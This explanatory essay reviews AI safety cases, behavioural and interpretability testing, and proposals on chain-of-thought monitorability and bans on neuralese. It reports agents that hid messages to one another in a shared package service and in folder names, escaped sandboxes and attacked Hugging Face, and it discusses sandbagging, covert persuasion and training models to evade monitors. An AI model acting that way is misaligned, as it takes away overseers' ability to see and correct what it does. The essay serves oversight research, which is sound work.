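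The reviewers did not measure whether this happens with Gemini, but an incident at OpenAI makes it plausible. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how OpenAI's agents began coordinating before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared a service for installing software packages and found they could use it to leave each other notes. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names. Testing one agent alone would have missed this ability because it depended on the shared service.

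Lu and Bengio treat the system's boundary as relative. It can enclose a model, or an agent with its own software and guards. Once assured, that combination can become a component of a larger system. This is a sensible way to divide the work as long as each safety case specifies its boundary, because results from inside a narrow boundary don't automatically hold for the larger system.

Barrett and colleagues say that people can improve the system model without having to "fully solve the internals of the black box". They ask for a description of its main functions, such as where knowledge about the deployment is stored, where goals come from and where planning happens. Engineers can find much of this in ordinary software, by reading the task instructions, the memory store and the program that splits a job into steps. But nobody knows how to find the goals in a trained network or confirm that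 it has none. Engineers can therefore use a good system model to trace how a bad aim in the network could lead to harm, but not to establish whether the network has that aim.

### Premises and test results

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, people caused the harm without hiding anything, because they had access to a powerful system whose ordinary checks failed.

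The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was less than half of the threshold they set for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's text is about scheming. But a malicious employee or agent with the same access as CrowdStrike's engineers could presumably have caused the same crash, so the objection still holds.

On the second premise, the reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two others counted weakly against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a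 test. The awareness tests recorded only what Gemini did, so they could not distinguish a model that failed to understand its situation from one that understood it and did nothing.

Any such result also goes out of date. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors for four months, but developers are trying to improve situational awareness because it makes agents more useful. An agent that works inside the company might also help write the code that tests or monitors the next model, and a safety case based on those tests would then depend partly on whether the earlier model was trustworthy.

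DeepMind has apparently not published a reply. It could fairly object that the reviewers judged the case as support for a decision to deploy Gemini, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as exploratory research. DeepMind had already listed several of the same doubts. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and they attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to the company.

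### Can behavioural tests verify the absence of something?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu generalize the reviewers' complaint about testing. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has some ability or to put limits on its bias. But they deny that tests can establish the absence of deception or a hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

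This is correct for a model that hides perfectly. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden aim. If an assistant with such an aim would always pass the tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%. If the tests would expose 30% of such assistants, and never wrongly accuse an honest one, a clean result lowers it to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%.

If the tests would expose 90%, it falls to about 1%. So behavioural tests can provide evidence of absence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well a model could hide. Nobody has a reliable figure for that, which is a good reason not to treat a clean record as verification, though the record still has some value as evidence.

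The same calculation applies to tools that look inside the network. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that detected 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those figures come from deception that researchers knew about, and the detection rate for an aim that nobody planted could be much lower. The paper also cites the blind audit of a planted objective as a success for interpretability, although the teams that succeeded also had the training data.

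The paper proposes that developers extend the access they already give outside testers. A developer would claim that its model reliably behaves in some way in a given setting, and support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- A probe predicts when the behaviour will occur.
- Changing particular components of the network weakens the behaviour.
- A comparison with the network before safety training indicates that this training produced the mechanism.

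The tester would repeat the analysis on protected hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result even if the repetition failed.

This seems worth trying, but it would do little to close the gap the paper identifies. The protocol covers only claims that a tester can check on a set of examples, such as that the model refuses to help make biological weapons, and the claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked that way. Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that internal evidence could end up as fragile as behavioural evidence. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

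The second half of the paper's title, about what governance demands, is less well supported than the first. The paper classifies 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments by the access that a real check would need. The classification involves judgment, and the authors compared only four of the 21 with the primary texts. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law through documents and its own statements, so such laws may demand less than the title implies. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but it sets no standard of accuracy.

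The paper treats limits on what a model can do as separate from the question of whether the model has a hidden aim. For many users, though, such limits are enough. The invoice company wants to avoid losing money, and a payment limit helps with that whether or not anyone can verify the assistant's aims.

### Safety cases for training runs

The model in the DeepMind case was already trained, but OpenAI wants the safety argument to start earlier. After its agents escaped from test environments in 2026, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. It proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

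The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. The programs that grade a model should not see its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that evades monitors. Developers should have models from the training run attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents work. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

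Test results go out of date throughout training because the weights keep changing, while a properly isolated sandbox works for any weights. But the argument for the sandbox assumes it has no flaws a model could exploit, which becomes less safe to assume as the model improves. OpenAI's agents escaped in July partly through a previously unknown flaw in the package service.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and now believed it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also said that the Hugging Face incident had shown why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxes alone, and that the company monitored all internal uses in which models had tools. Outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge whether these avoid the problems the reviewers found in DeepMind's.

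### What developers could disclose about architecture

The invoice company can write most of its own safety case, but only the model's developer knows how much unseen reasoning the network's architecture allows. In *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability provides similar insight. The Forum added that other considerations might override this preference, so a developer can follow the advice and still choose a different architecture.

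People outside OpenAI were arguing about GPT-6 Astra's depth without a published figure. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies for regular, externally verified reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that was at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies could keep the architecture secret, because the verifier might rely on employee interviews and a way for employees to report false statements.

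Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method, so that anyone could work out roughly what the figure meant. This would remove much of the ambiguity in the Astra dispute, in which OpenAI's chief scientist compared Astra's depth with that of GPT-4, whose architecture is also secret. Redwood acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure, since agents that share parts of their stored hidden states could exchange unreadable messages with little increase in depth.

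Companies would therefore also report how easy their models are to monitor and let outside experts run their own tests. A tester might first ask a model to do a forbidden task without alerting a monitor, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would persuade it to use one of them.

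### Binding the architecture or the result

Disclosure alone would not stop a company from building a model that nobody can monitor. The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* considers what a binding commitment should cover. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in hidden states or in text that people can't follow.

The opening post favours a commitment about results, under which companies would use a model internally only if it could not complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after training intended to bring out its ability to evade the monitor. The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice. The best argument for this rule is that it addresses the danger directly, whether a model becomes hard to monitor because of its architecture, its training or its growing ability. The rule also lets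 a company use an unusual architecture if the company can show that its monitors still work. A company that failed the test could improve its monitors or undo the change that caused the problem.

One participant in the discussion argues for a commitment about architecture, mainly because companies would make the decision before training a model. By the time a company can test a finished model, it has spent a great deal of money, and staff who want to release the model would dispute whether the test was fair. Retraining with a different architecture would also be extremely expensive. The tests cover only kinds of sabotage that someone has thought of. A new architecture might also do little harm at first but make unseen reasoning improve faster with each generation, so that clear evidence arrived only after the company depended on the architecture. A ban on architectures with unlimited serial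 depth could use a mathematical definition, which developers could apply before training.

The opening post replies that a company would be easier to persuade to drop an architecture once there was evidence of harm. That may be true of the company's next model, but it doesn't help much with the model it has just paid for.

DiffusionGemma and Astra give some support to the rule about results. A strict limit on depth might have blocked DiffusionGemma, which was about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart. The limit would probably have allowed Astra, if OpenAI's statement about its depth is accurate, even though Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But these cases can't test the worry about later generations. A company could also accept both rules, which the reply suggests because a limit on architecture would leave fewer disputes to settle with the later test.

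OpenAI has since moved toward a rule based on results. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

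To place the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' results, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
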